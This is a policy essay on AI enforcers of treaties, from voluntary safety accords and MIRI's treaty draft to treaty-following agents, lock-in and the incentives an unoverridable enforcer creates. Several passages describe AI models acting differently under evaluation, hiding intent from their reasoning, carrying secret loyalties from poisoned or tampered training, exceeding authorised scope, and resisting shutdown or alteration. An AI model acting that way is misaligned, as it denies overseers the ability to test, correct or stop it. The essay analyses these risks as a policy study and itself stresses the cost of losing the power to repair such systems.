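The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord leaves open who will choose the auditors and which standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the team that reviews foreign investment in the United States observes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the safeguards. They use "will" only for their firmest promise, which is to meet regularly about standards.

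CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January 2027. These steps could change how the companies behave, but they do not restrict what the government may do with AI.

They also do not bind the next administration. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the safeguards into law "over time". The firm adds that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the same principles. A law would be harder to undo than a one-page accord. Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

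### Leaving a treaty on superintelligence

The strictest terms for withdrawing from an AI treaty are still only a proposal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban the largest training runs, put clusters of AI chips under international monitoring and create an agency to inspect them. MIRI expects AI far more capable than humans to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods.

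| Agreement | Notice required | Condition for leaving | Position after leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 6 months, after 5 years' membership | None | Still answers for earlier conduct |
| Mine ban | 6 months, or longer during a war | Must explain its reasons | May use mines |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | The treaty no longer forbids nuclear weapons |
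| MIRI's draft | 12 months | The same | Has given up its AI chip clusters; others may still use force |

MIRI takes the "supreme interests" test from nuclear treaties, and the withdrawing state would still judge for itself whether it had met it. The difference is that during the twelve months the state would have to send its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, or permanently disable them, under the agency's supervision. A hawkish successor could leave, but it could not lawfully keep the equipment it wanted to use.

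Leaving would not end the enforcement either, unlike Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe. The draft allows member states to take "Protective Actions" against any country, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They should normally try sanctions and similar measures first, but they could go as far as sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

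Under MIRI's proposal, before approving a transfer of chipmaking equipment, the agency would also assess the risk that the receiving state might withdraw from the treaty. A country with a strong opposition party that promised to leave could then find it harder to get the equipment, even while its present government obeyed every rule.

These terms would constrain a hawk much more than the mine ban does, if the other members enforced them. But a new American or Chinese government could keep its chips and bar inspectors, and the other members would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. If they would not, the draft's strongest provision would work mainly against weaker states.

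The terms also require a government to give up much more sovereignty. A government that left because its rival was cheating would have to give up its own chips while the rival kept building. The other members might stop the rival, but if they failed, the government would have lost its main means of catching up.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a related MIRI proposal that would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. Ratifying a treaty with these terms would take 67 votes in the Senate. In September 2015, 42 senators supported Obama's much milder agreement with Iran.

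## What would make an AI enforcer impossible to override

An AI system would be harder to defy than a court only if it took over work that governments now do themselves. If an AI system drafted opinions for the judges in Strasbourg, a government could defy them as easily as it can today, but it would find it much harder to defy a system that ran the prisons and answered to no minister.

| AI system | What it would do | How one government could escape |
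| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | Tell a court whether a state has broken its commitment | Ignore the court |
| Treaty-following agent | Refuse state orders that would breach a treaty | Shut the agent down, or give the order to someone else |
| Penalising system | Also impose a penalty, such as paying a deposit to the victims | Accept the penalty, or move its assets out of reach first |
| Unoverridable enforcer | Also keep working when a government tries to switch it off, alter it, disobey it or leave | It could not |

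An AI adviser would help a court decide cases, and AI refusals and penalties would help carry out its decisions. Only an AI enforcer that was impossible to override would prevent a government from leaving.

AI could already do much of the adviser's work. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written pleadings in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The pleadings earned average to superior scores and a few nearly perfect ones, though judges thought the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying an unwritten rule of international law, but did not use it. The models drew on sources such as charities' reports instead of what states do and say. Models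 have improved since, so these tests probably understate what an AI adviser could do now.

### How a treaty-following agent would work

Maas and Olasunkanmi want states to deploy AI agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a designated treaty. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. Two or more states would first agree on the treaty's text, then make sure their agents were designed to follow it. The proposal focuses on new treaties about AI, such as a ban on using agents to attack another country's power grid, though the same method might later work for human rights treaties. Because AI agents can search very long documents quickly, the text could include rules for a single military base or undersea cable, as well as rules that apply only once some future technology exists.

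Suppose a minister tells an agent to prepare an attack on a neighbour's power grid. In the simplest version of the proposal, the agent would go through these steps before acting:

1. Check whether the goal, or any step towards it, might breach the treaty.
2. Find the relevant provision and work through its plausible meanings.
3. If the text is unclear, consult other rules of international law or the rulings of the treaty's tribunal.
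4. Estimate how likely the action is to be a breach.
5. Refuse if that likelihood is higher than the treaty allows, and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

Much would depend on the level of legal risk the treaty permitted. If the limit were 20 per cent and the agent estimated a 30 per cent chance that an order would lead to a breach, the agent would refuse the order. A government that wanted to constrain its successors would ask for a low limit, but its own agents would then also refuse some lawful orders.

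The agent would check only whether the action was lawful. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject having it weigh the sanctions its government might face, because such an agent would break the treaty whenever the gain from a breach outweighed them.

Agents could interpret the treaty using the ordinary rules of international law, which are based on the normal meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. But those rules often allow more than one defensible reading, and a foreign ministry's lawyers tend to choose the one that suits their government. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want agents that favor their own government's reading to some degree, in which case two countries' agents could apply the same treaty differently. Their main remedy is a tribunal of human judges whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases in advance.

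The other governments would need proof that a state was using treaty-following agents. Inspectors could compare the weights of the model in use (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with those of an approved version. Another option is to make every agent connect to a certified server, which could check a random sample of its legal judgments against those of an independent AI agent. The server could also supply the agents' restrictions. Whoever ran the server would hold much of the real power, and a government that ran its own would be certifying its own compliance.

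### What the state would still control

A government would have several ways to override treaty-following agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi assume that a state can, or should be able to, stop its agents at a moment's notice. One of their arguments for holding the state legally responsible for its agents depends on this control, so an agent that its government could not stop would fit their proposal badly.

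If an agent at the defence ministry refused an order, the minister could try giving it to an agent in a department outside the treaty, a private contractor or a human official. The treaty could cover every AI agent in the country, but that would mean policing companies as well as ministries, and a government might still run unapproved agents in a hidden data centre. The proposal also leaves open when a state should be allowed to withdraw.

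A treaty-following agent therefore mainly constrains a government that keeps using it. The constraint could still be serious if agents did most of the state's routine work, because a new government that wanted to remove them would have to replace much of its administration at once.

Strasbourg's judgments depend heavily on judges and officials inside the state, and AI agents that obeyed every order would make those people less important. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that human officials may refuse an illegal order on moral grounds, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution after the next election. They cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to machines, and the machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

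A hostile successor with obedient AI agents would need fewer willing human accomplices. In the entry-threshold formula, this would raise L (the loss under that successor) and lower e (the share of that loss that an ordinary court could prevent). AI agents that followed the treaty instead might do little more than restore the resistance that human officials used to provide.

### Preserving a founding text

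An enforcer that no government could alter would need a way to keep following its original instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this possible for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

Part of the argument is ordinary computer engineering. If a computer stores several copies of the same data and uses the version held by the majority, the chance of an error falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose each copy of one item in the text has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03 per cent, and with five it is about 0.001 per cent. Keeping the copies in different countries would also protect the text against fires and earthquakes.

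A perfectly preserved text can still be unclear. Finnveden and his colleagues note that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas that new technologies have created. They propose preserving an interpreter along with the text, an AI system that has learned in detail what the founders meant. In a hard case, the institution would start fresh copies of the original interpreter, give each a different summary of the facts and have them discuss the answer. If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose an option that was imperfect but clearly not disastrous.

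Fresh copies are useful because an AI system that keeps learning about the world might gradually change its aims. The institution could frequently return its working systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. If it was very worried about change, it could also stop philosophical inquiry or technological progress, so perfect stability could require large sacrifices.

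Finally, to address outside attack, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance whose AI systems do all the work it needs to survive. No strike or mutiny could stop it, and it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent a successful revolt.

The argument rests on some very large assumptions. One is that somebody can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges nobody yet knows how to do. It suggests that this case is easier than the general problem, because the systems would not need to be much more capable than humans and a dominant institution could spend freely on testing them. Another is that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. The argument is only that this would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

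The blog Cold Takes relied on a similar idea in a series of essays on why this may be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, the blog's author calls his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors are fairly confident that information can be preserved, but less confident that AI systems' aims can be kept fixed, because they cannot rule out every source of change.

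Redundancy protects against independent errors but not shared ones, a limit that matters particularly for law. If every copy of the interpreter starts with the same mistaken idea of what counts as a free election, a vote among the copies will confirm the mistake. The founders may also have chosen ambiguous wording because they disagreed about what it should mean. A preserved interpreter would then have to adopt one side's reading or a compromise, and might apply it long after both sides had left politics.

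A government that fears its rivals needs far less than this, because protection for a few decades would usually be enough. That makes the technical problem much easier, but the political problem remains. A new democracy worried about a coup cannot create an institution with uncontested military dominance. It could only join one that the great powers had already built, on terms they set.

### Removing the option

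Most of the enforcers in this history work by making a breach expensive or embarrassing. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make a breach extremely difficult or impossible. To back a promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, the United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to threaten it, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them for that purpose even when the operator asks. A guarantee that worked would solve the type-shift problem because it would hold whoever became president.

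They see serious difficulties in making such a guarantee work:

- Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.
- Other countries would have to verify that the known systems were safe and also that no secret ones existed.
- A system that refused to design a weapon might still do research that helped people to design one.
- AI systems help to build their successors, so each generation would have to refuse to build a next one without the same guarantee.

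A human rights guarantee would have similar gaps. An agent might refuse to list journalists to arrest, but still build the address database a police officer would need to write the list by hand. An agent that refused to build any such database would be of little use to a tax office.

Restrictions built into the chips might be harder to remove than restrictions trained into the AI. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible restrictions of this kind might take several more years to develop.

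They also warn that a method of fixing the behaviour of AI systems indefinitely would work just as well for malicious principles as for good ones.

### What AI would change in each route of escape

Governments have escaped enforcers by leaving, disobeying, filling courts with allies, reinterpreting their promises, and withholding money or cooperation. An AI enforcer would make some of these methods much harder and change where others take place.

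Of the ways a government can override an enforcer, AI would change disobedience the most. A government that loses at the European Court of Human Rights today can carry on because its own staff do the work that the ruling condemns. If AI agents that followed the treaty did that work, they would stop. But people could still keep a prisoner locked up. Osman Kavala stayed in his Turkish prison after the court ordered his release because people kept the doors locked, and an AI system in another country could only have repeated the order. Even if it had controlled the electronic locks, the guards could have fitted a padlock.

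AI would do less to stop a government from leaving. A system based abroad could keep judging a state's conduct after the state withdrew, and could pay out a deposit without waiting for politicians to agree. It could also prevent a government from quietly shortening the notice period. But a government willing to lose the deposit could still tell its officials to ignore the system, much as Russia did with the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

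A government that wanted to control an AI enforcer would try to influence the people who train, update and certify it. It could not rely on appointing friendly judges, because copies of an AI system do not retire, and money and promotion would not tempt them. Hungary's plan for choosing its European prosecutors shows how much can depend on an obscure appointment. The stakes would be higher with AI, because a single corrupt update could change every copy of the enforcer overnight, whereas a government packing a court has to replace the judges one by one.

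A fixed interpreter would leave less room for reinterpretation, but a government could try to manipulate the evidence it uses. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence what AI systems learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. A government could similarly spread false accounts of how states had applied a treaty, which could distort the enforcer's reading because later practice is one guide to a treaty's meaning. The enforcer could rely only on authenticated records, but a government could also lie in its official ones. For example, a prison doctor could write that a beaten man died of heart failure, and that record could mislead an AI judge as easily as a human one.

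An AI enforcer would need money for electricity, chips and maintenance, and its founders could provide some of that in advance. Cooperation is harder to secure in advance, because the enforcer would still need people or sensors inside prisons and barracks, and a hostile government could keep them out.

Physical control limits all these gains. The police can cut the power if the enforcer's computers are in the country it supervises, and the host government can cut it if they are abroad, perhaps in return for a favour. No single government could stop the system everywhere if it had copies in twenty countries, but each could still block it at home. The enforcer would need force, its own or that of other states, to compel a government that controlled its own territory.

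A coalition of neighbours might supply enough force to constrain a small country, as one did in the Gambia in 2017. An enforcer that a nuclear power could not override would have to be something close to the dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in*. That would be a new world power, and it would be strange to create such a power for fear of one particular successor.

### How far anyone could trust it in late 2026

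Maas and Olasunkanmi thought in 2025 that AI agents were still too brittle and unreliable for their proposal, though they expected better ones fairly soon. In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that getting AI systems to reliably refuse certain kinds of requests was still an unsolved technical problem. AI has become much more capable since then, but developers have paused or withheld some of their most advanced systems because those systems did not reliably stay within the scope their operators had authorised.

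These failures are more relevant to what happens after a judgment than to the judgment itself. The systems were doing other work, so the failures are not direct evidence of how well AI would judge a human rights case. If an AI adviser exceeds its instructions, a judge can throw away the bad opinion it produces, but a system that does so while controlling bank accounts or prison doors can do harm before anyone reads its reasoning.

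A very small error rate could still be too high. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a single agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. At 100,000 decisions, an agent that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would make ten mistakes a year, and a thousand such agents would make 10,000. Many of these mistakes would be trivial, but some might free a dangerous man or stop a lawful military operation.

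Testing would not settle whether an AI enforcer will follow the treaty, because AI systems sometimes behave differently when they can tell they are being evaluated. Their written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how they reach their conclusions, and experiments have shown that penalising visible signs of bad intent can teach a model to leave them out of that reasoning. An inspector might therefore certify an agent that follows the treaty only under inspection. A highly capable agent might also defend a bad interpretation of the treaty so well that human lawyers could not find the flaw.

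The developers could pause or withhold their systems because they had kept the power to do so. An irrevocable enforcer would remove that power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an enforcer has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing a serious fault. If people can repair each fault within a year, they should expect to spend less than four months of the next thirty years under a faulty enforcer. If they can never repair it, they should expect to spend about four years under one, with a 26 per cent chance that it will be faulty at the end of the thirty years.

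Developers may make AI systems reliable enough to greatly reduce that 1 per cent. But founders who wanted to give up the power to repair the system would need to be confident of that reliability before they had seen it operate for thirty years. The commitment would also have to survive situations that no test had included, such as a hostile government looking for flaws.

### Who could correct it

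An AI enforcer that no single government can override could still be corrected by several governments acting together. The European Convention on Human Rights works similarly, since the members of the Council of Europe can amend it only together. For an AI enforcer, ten governments might each hold a key, for example, and the software might accept changes only when seven of them agreed.

With those rules, a hostile government would need six allies to weaken the system, but any four governments could block a repair. A lower threshold would make it easier to repair the system, but also easier for governments that want to be free of the enforcer to agree to weaken it. The autocrats who endorse one another's elections would be obvious candidates for such a deal.

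*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more attractive kind of stability, in which an institution resists every change except those that come from approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is a problem for the lock-in argument, because a hostile successor may come to power through a democratic vote. An enforcer that could be changed by one national election would not constrain that successor. The approved source would have to include more than one country's electorate or take longer than one term of office. For example, a change could require votes in two successive parliaments with an election in between, which the enforcer would have to keep fair.

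*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a strong commitment also removes recourse if things go wrong. A government that cannot go back on its promise is also unable to correct a mistake in it. Shared control restores some recourse but works slowly, so an enforcer that began freezing the wrong bank accounts might do a lot of damage before seven governments agreed on a fix.

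One way around this would be to require fewer governments to agree to a pause than to a permanent change. Three keys might be enough to pause the system for a month, while changing it permanently would still take seven. But a new government could use that month to arrest the opposition. Founders would have to decide whether they were more afraid of a faulty machine that nobody could stop quickly or a hostile successor that could pause the system with the help of two other governments.

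## Which domestic groups would want an AI enforcer

Whether a government should fear a faulty AI enforcer more than a hostile successor depends on how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Nobody can measure this for an AI enforcer that does not exist, but the entry-threshold formula can still show how much a government would have to fear its rivals before it wanted an enforcer it could never switch off.

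*Treaty-Following AI*, *AGI and Lock-in* and Patell and Guest's work on reassuring foreign rivals don't consider this motive. No published work seems to make or reject the lock-in argument for an AI enforcer, and no poll seems to ask voters whether they would accept one. The nearest evidence is a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, which found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, though 69 per cent of British respondents were against it. People who are fed up with politicians may like that idea without wanting an AI enforcer that no later parliament could remove.

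### The threshold for a stronger enforcer

All the numbers here are invented. In the starting case, the harm L is 100, an ordinary court prevents 30 per cent of it (e), the sovereignty cost c is 4, and the threshold is 12 per cent. An AI enforcer that prevented 95 per cent of the harm at the same sovereignty cost would lower the threshold to 4 per cent, and therefore many more governments would want it.

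The cost, c, would probably be higher with an AI enforcer. A government that loses in Strasbourg largely chooses how to comply and can take years over it. An enforcer that cannot be overridden would take that latitude away from every later government, including the decent ones. If c rose to 25, the threshold would be about 21 per cent. The break-even point is a c of about 12.7, where the AI enforcer's cost and the harm it prevents are both a little over three times the court's.

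The enforcer might also make a serious error that nobody could correct. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent and the error would cost the country 200, whoever governs. That adds an expected cost of 10, and the threshold becomes

(c + 10) / (c + e·L)

With c back at 4, this is 14/99, or about 14 per cent. The AI enforcer is then harder to justify than the ordinary court, although it prevents three times as much harm. Its threshold would be lower than the court's only if the chance of an uncorrectable error were less than about 3.8 per cent.

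The threshold applies only to a choice between joining and doing nothing. A government that could have an ordinary court should choose the AI enforcer only if the extra protection outweighs the extra drawbacks, a condition that is usually harder to meet.

| Enforcer | e | c | Expected cost of error | Better than nothing above | Better than the court above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary court | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 12% | – |
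| AI, same cost | 0.95 | 4 | 0 | 4% | always |
| AI, higher cost | 0.95 | 25 | 0 | 21% | 24% |
| AI, same cost, with risk of error | 0.95 | 4 | 10 | 14% | 15% |
| AI, higher cost, with risk of error | 0.95 | 25 | 10 | 29% | 36% |

The new democracy that puts the danger at 20 per cent can expect to gain 2.8 from the court, but it would lose 11 by joining the AI enforcer in the last row.

Permanence is therefore attractive only if protection grows faster than the loss of sovereignty and the risk of error. That will be difficult because the same features tend to increase all three. For example, a government will replace its AI systems many times, and someone has to ensure that each new generation still follows the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers giving this job to the existing agents, but warns that they might need so much access and authority that most states would refuse, and that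 the arrangement would be dangerous if the agents' aims were wrong.

### New democrats

The lock-in argument best fits democrats in a new democracy who face a strong authoritarian party. An AI enforcer that no one could override would not depend, as an ordinary court does, on judges and reporters whom a dictator can silence. In the earlier example of a democracy that fears both a strongman and a dictator, the court prevents 1.75 units of expected harm, a seventh of it by restraining the dictator. An AI enforcer that stopped 95 per cent of the harm from either would prevent 7.6 units, five-eighths of it by restraining the dictator.

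New democrats also have unusually good reasons to want discretion. They often inherit judges, generals and broadcasters loyal to the old regime, and removing them can involve legally doubtful steps. In December 2023 Poland's new government dismissed the heads of the public broadcasters, which Law and Justice had turned into party mouthpieces. Even some of the government's sympathisers questioned whether the way it did this was legal. A very strict enforcer might have protected the old party's appointees from the newly elected government.

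A new government might therefore want to finish this work before it joined. By then, it may fear the old party less and so have less reason to join.

### Parties that have just fought each other

The arithmetic is most favourable for two parties of similar strength that have just fought a civil war. If each puts the other's chance of winning power at 50 per cent, each can expect to gain 13 from an ordinary court and 25 from even the costliest AI enforcer in the table. Each side also has a reason to accept the loss of its own freedom, because the other may refuse to disarm without a guarantee. Simmons and Danner give this reason for violent governments joining the International Criminal Court.

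Such parties would struggle to trust the machine. Neither is likely to have the experts to inspect it, and each would suspect that the other side, or a foreign patron, had tampered with it. Peace agreements also tend to be vague on the most painful questions, because vagueness lets both sides sign. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that states can sometimes agree only on superficial ideas, and that more detailed treaties won't necessarily solve this. An enforcer needs answers to the questions a vague agreement leaves open, so the parties would have to settle them when they trust each other least.

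A settlement that ends a war can also become unjust in peacetime. The 1995 agreement that ended the war in Bosnia reserved the three seats of the country's presidency for one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two politicians, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not run for the presidency. Bosnia had still not changed the rule fifteen years later. A permanent enforcer of the 1995 agreement would have had to protect the rule, while one enforcing the European Convention on Human Rights would have had to strike it down, perhaps when many Bosnians still thought it was keeping the peace.

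### Permanent minorities

A minority that never expects to govern loses almost no freedom of action when an enforcer constrains the government, and every change of government brings some risk that the new one will be hostile to it. Such a group should therefore want a strong enforcer more consistently than any political party does.

But minorities do not sign treaties, so they need a patron, as the German speakers of South Tyrol had in Austria, or a majority that needs their votes or cooperation. They may have that kind of support only once in a generation, which makes a permanent guarantee especially valuable to them.

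An AI enforcer might be worst at judging the cases that matter most to a minority. *Treaty-Following AI* cites evidence that some language models attribute human rights more readily to some identity groups than to others. A majority that discovered such a fault could press for a repair, if one were possible, but a small minority would have trouble even getting others to notice it. A Roma organisation, for example, would be wise to ask how the system had performed on Roma cases before agreeing to make it permanent.

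### Outgoing rulers

Outgoing rulers who want an amnesty would probably be the strongest supporters of an AI enforcer. They fear prison, and they would give up almost nothing by accepting the enforcer because they are about to lose power. They may also care little about an error by the enforcer that would hurt the country after they have gone.

Dictators have good reason to doubt today's promises of amnesty or asylum. Uruguay's amnesty survived two popular votes before the Inter-American Court ruled against it. Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, resigned in 2003 and took asylum in Nigeria, but Nigeria gave him up in 2006 and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years. A dictator who has seen this may decide it is safer to stay in office. If an AI enforcer could make an amnesty certain, some dictators might leave earlier, and that could save many lives.

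However, a ruler who knows he can always get a permanent amnesty has less reason to avoid crimes. The offer to leave in exchange for immunity is also close to extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats and extortion among the problems that arise around commitments by AI systems. An enforcer that could guarantee a promise whatever happened would also guarantee promises made under threat.

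An amnesty is also harder to enforce with software than a limit on what a ministry's AI agents may do. The enforcer would have to stop human police officers from arresting the man the amnesty protects. If they arrested him anyway, it could pay a large deposit to him or his family, but he might prefer to live in a country with no extradition treaty.

### Governments that want to keep an arms limit

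A government that has negotiated an arms limit may want to protect it from a hawkish successor. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance that the limit would leave the country dangerously weak raised c to 9 and the threshold to 23 per cent. If an AI enforcer raised e to 0.95 and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent.

But permanence also gives the limit more time to become dangerous. If the chance of dangerous weakness rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the threshold would be back at 23 per cent. A 50 per cent chance is not absurd for an agreement without end. Five European countries decided within 13 to 22 years of joining the mine ban that it had become dangerous for them.

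The pressure for a stricter enforcer may come mostly from foreign governments. *Treaty-Following AI* describes deals in which the leading AI states promise to share the technology's benefits with others. Lagging states may fear that the leader will break its promise once it is too far ahead for them to stop it. If the leader's own AI agents carried out the transfers and would not stop, the promise might become nearly irrevocable. A leading state's government might agree to this in return for something such as restraint by its rivals, even if it had no domestic opponent in mind.

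### Who would oppose it

A party that expects to win most elections has little reason to accept an AI enforcer. In the earlier insurance example, a court left the governing party 4 units worse off, so a party that expected to govern 90% of the time wanted one only if its protection in opposition was worth more than 36 units. If an AI enforcer left the governing party 25 units worse off, that protection would have to be worth more than 225 units, which is more than twice the harm expected from a dictator in the starting case. With the same AI enforcer, two parties that alternated equally would each need protection worth only 25 units.

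Secure democracies would stay out too. A government that puts the chance of a hostile successor at 1 per cent is below the 4 per cent threshold for accepting even an AI enforcer that never fails and takes no more sovereignty than a court. With the 5 per cent risk of an uncorrectable error, the threshold would be above 10 per cent even if the enforcer took no sovereignty. The Scandinavian governments could accept individual petition early because they expected to lose few cases, but a government that follows the rules would still be exposed to an AI enforcer's errors.

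This is a serious problem because many of the countries with the money, chips and engineers to build an AI enforcer are old democracies. But even an old democracy can feel insecure. When Congress made it harder for a president to leave NATO, its members plainly thought the chance of a dangerous president was well above 1 per cent. If politicians in both American parties came to see the other party as a threat to democracy, the United States would look more like the evenly matched case. But each party would then have to agree on the rules with an opponent it thought was planning to destroy democracy.

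Many officials would object as well. Hirschl argues that senior judges gain influence from a constitutional court, but they could lose it to an AI enforcer. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, bodies that already have the last word on a treaty might resist a new interpreter that took over some of their authority. Prosecutors, prison governors and foreign ministry lawyers would have similar complaints. Some of these would be about status, but an official who has spent years deciding which prisoners are safe to release may also know things that the rules leave out.

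The companies that train, certify and host an AI enforcer would gain influence. They might become its most effective supporters, for reasons that have little to do with who wins the next election.

### Striking before the enforcer starts

An enforcer that no one can override gives an authoritarian party a reason to seize power before the enforcer starts operating, because the party couldn't escape the constraint later. A rival who could escape later would have no urgent reason to attack the constraint now.

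Suppose unconstrained power is worth 100 to the party, which has a 20 per cent chance of gaining it at the next election. A coup today would have a 10 per cent chance of success, and a failed attempt would leave the party 5 worse off. Waiting is worth 20 and a coup 5.5, so the party waits. With an ordinary court that blocks 30 per cent of what the party wants to do, waiting is worth 14 and the party still waits. With an AI enforcer that will block 95 per cent, waiting is worth only 1, so the party attempts the coup.

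If the founders tried to avoid this by building the system in secret and switching it on without warning, voters would not have agreed to it and outsiders would not have tested it, which would be a poor basis for a permanent system. Secrecy would also be difficult, since even joining an existing prosecutor's office was due to take Hungary more than a year.

A weaker enforcer would be safer. In this example, the party keeps waiting as long as the enforcer prevents less than about 72 per cent of what the party wants to do. The founders could also start the system in stages, though a patient rival would foresee the end result.

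Giving the rival a reason to want the enforcer would probably help more. If the system also protected the party in opposition, for instance against trumped-up prosecutions, losing an election would be less frightening. In the example, protection worth 6 to the party whenever it lost would again make waiting slightly better than a coup. This could work with a party that mainly fears its opponents, but not with one that thinks it has a right to rule and regards elections as a fraud.

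### Who writes the rules and who holds the keys

Another objection is that whoever drafts the rules will entrench a party's programme and call it protecting democracy. Waldron's sober citizens would then permanently lose their argument about rights to whichever side was in office when the technology was ready.

An AI enforcer would make this temptation worse in one respect. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that if a treaty only lists forbidden acts, AI agents may find loopholes, so the text should also state its aims clearly. Politicians often fill a preamble with fine words that require nothing of them. If an AI enforcer used those words to decide every doubtful case, it could determine how a country taxes its citizens a century later based on a phrase such as "economic freedom" or "social justice".

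One remedy is to limit the enforcer to a few matters, such as holding elections on time and not imprisoning opponents. That reduces the risk, but parties could still dispute what a fair election involves. A better safeguard is to require the main rivals to agree on the text, as South Korea's parties did over their constitutional court. A party afraid enough to want an AI enforcer would find this hard to accept, because it would need the agreement of the rival it wants to restrain. Even with this safeguard, two large parties can still agree to protect themselves from everybody else.

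Foreign governments would also have to agree, since a single country that ran its own enforcer could switch it off, and this might give them a lot of leverage. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, its constitution contained basic articles that nobody could lawfully amend, and Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the arrangement by treaty. The articles gave the Turkish Cypriot minority a share of power that many Greek Cypriots thought excessive. In 1963 the president proposed thirteen changes to the constitution, and fighting broke out within weeks. After a coup backed by Greece's military government in 1974, Turkey invaded, citing its rights under the treaty, and its troops still occupy part of the country.

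A foreign government that helped run an AI enforcer could pressure a small member without an army, by threatening to delay a repair or offering to help weaken a rule in exchange for a military base. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could publish the instructions their agents follow, including the hidden text that developers place before each conversation. The members would still have to check that the agents were running on those instructions. The governments that shared control would also have hostile successors of their own.

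The present government may also be the one that needs constraining, as Orbán's did with the International Criminal Court. Citizens might see this as a good reason to have an enforcer, but the politicians who have to approve it will see it as a reason for caution. They could ask for a delayed start so that it mostly constrains later governments. That would reduce the burden on them, but it would also give an authoritarian rival more time to strike first.

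### Coups that need fewer people

AI might make this more urgent. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest obstacles to seizing power, the need for many people to cooperate. They describe three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that survives testing and passes into later versions. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

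If they are right, L rises and an ordinary court's e falls. Suppose L doubles to 200 and the court prevents only 10 per cent of the harm. The costliest AI enforcer in the table is then better than the court when the chance of a hostile successor exceeds 16 per cent, down from 36 per cent. The new democracy, where that chance is 20 per cent, now has a good reason to join, which it did not have before.

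This seems to be the best argument for expecting demand to grow. It requires only that politicians understand what their rivals could do with AI, even if they fear those rivals no more than they do today.

But the same argument makes an enforcer that cannot be overridden more dangerous. Somebody might still correct a secret loyalty in an ordinary ministry's AI, but in a system that nobody can switch off, it would be a successful coup with no remedy. Anyone who considers secret loyalties a serious threat should therefore find it very hard to trust such a system. If this possibility raised the chance of an uncorrectable error from 5 to 15 per cent, the threshold above which the AI enforcer is better than the court would be about 27 per cent, and the new democracy should stay out again.

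Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend less drastic defences: rules against using AI for coups, independent checks of AI systems for secret loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. A government could adopt most of these under domestic law. Its successor could repeal the law, but might not have time to do so and rebuild the state's AI systems before opponents noticed.

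A treaty could reinforce that law. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states might agree to stop their AI agents from supporting coups against governments that are "democratically elected or simply incumbent". Those two versions would attract very different members. Dictators would gladly sign a treaty that protected any incumbent, since it would serve much the same purpose as the Holy Alliance. It also wouldn't stop an elected president from using AI to stay in office after his term. Only the version limited to elected governments serves the purpose of the lock-in argument, and someone would have to decide which elections count.

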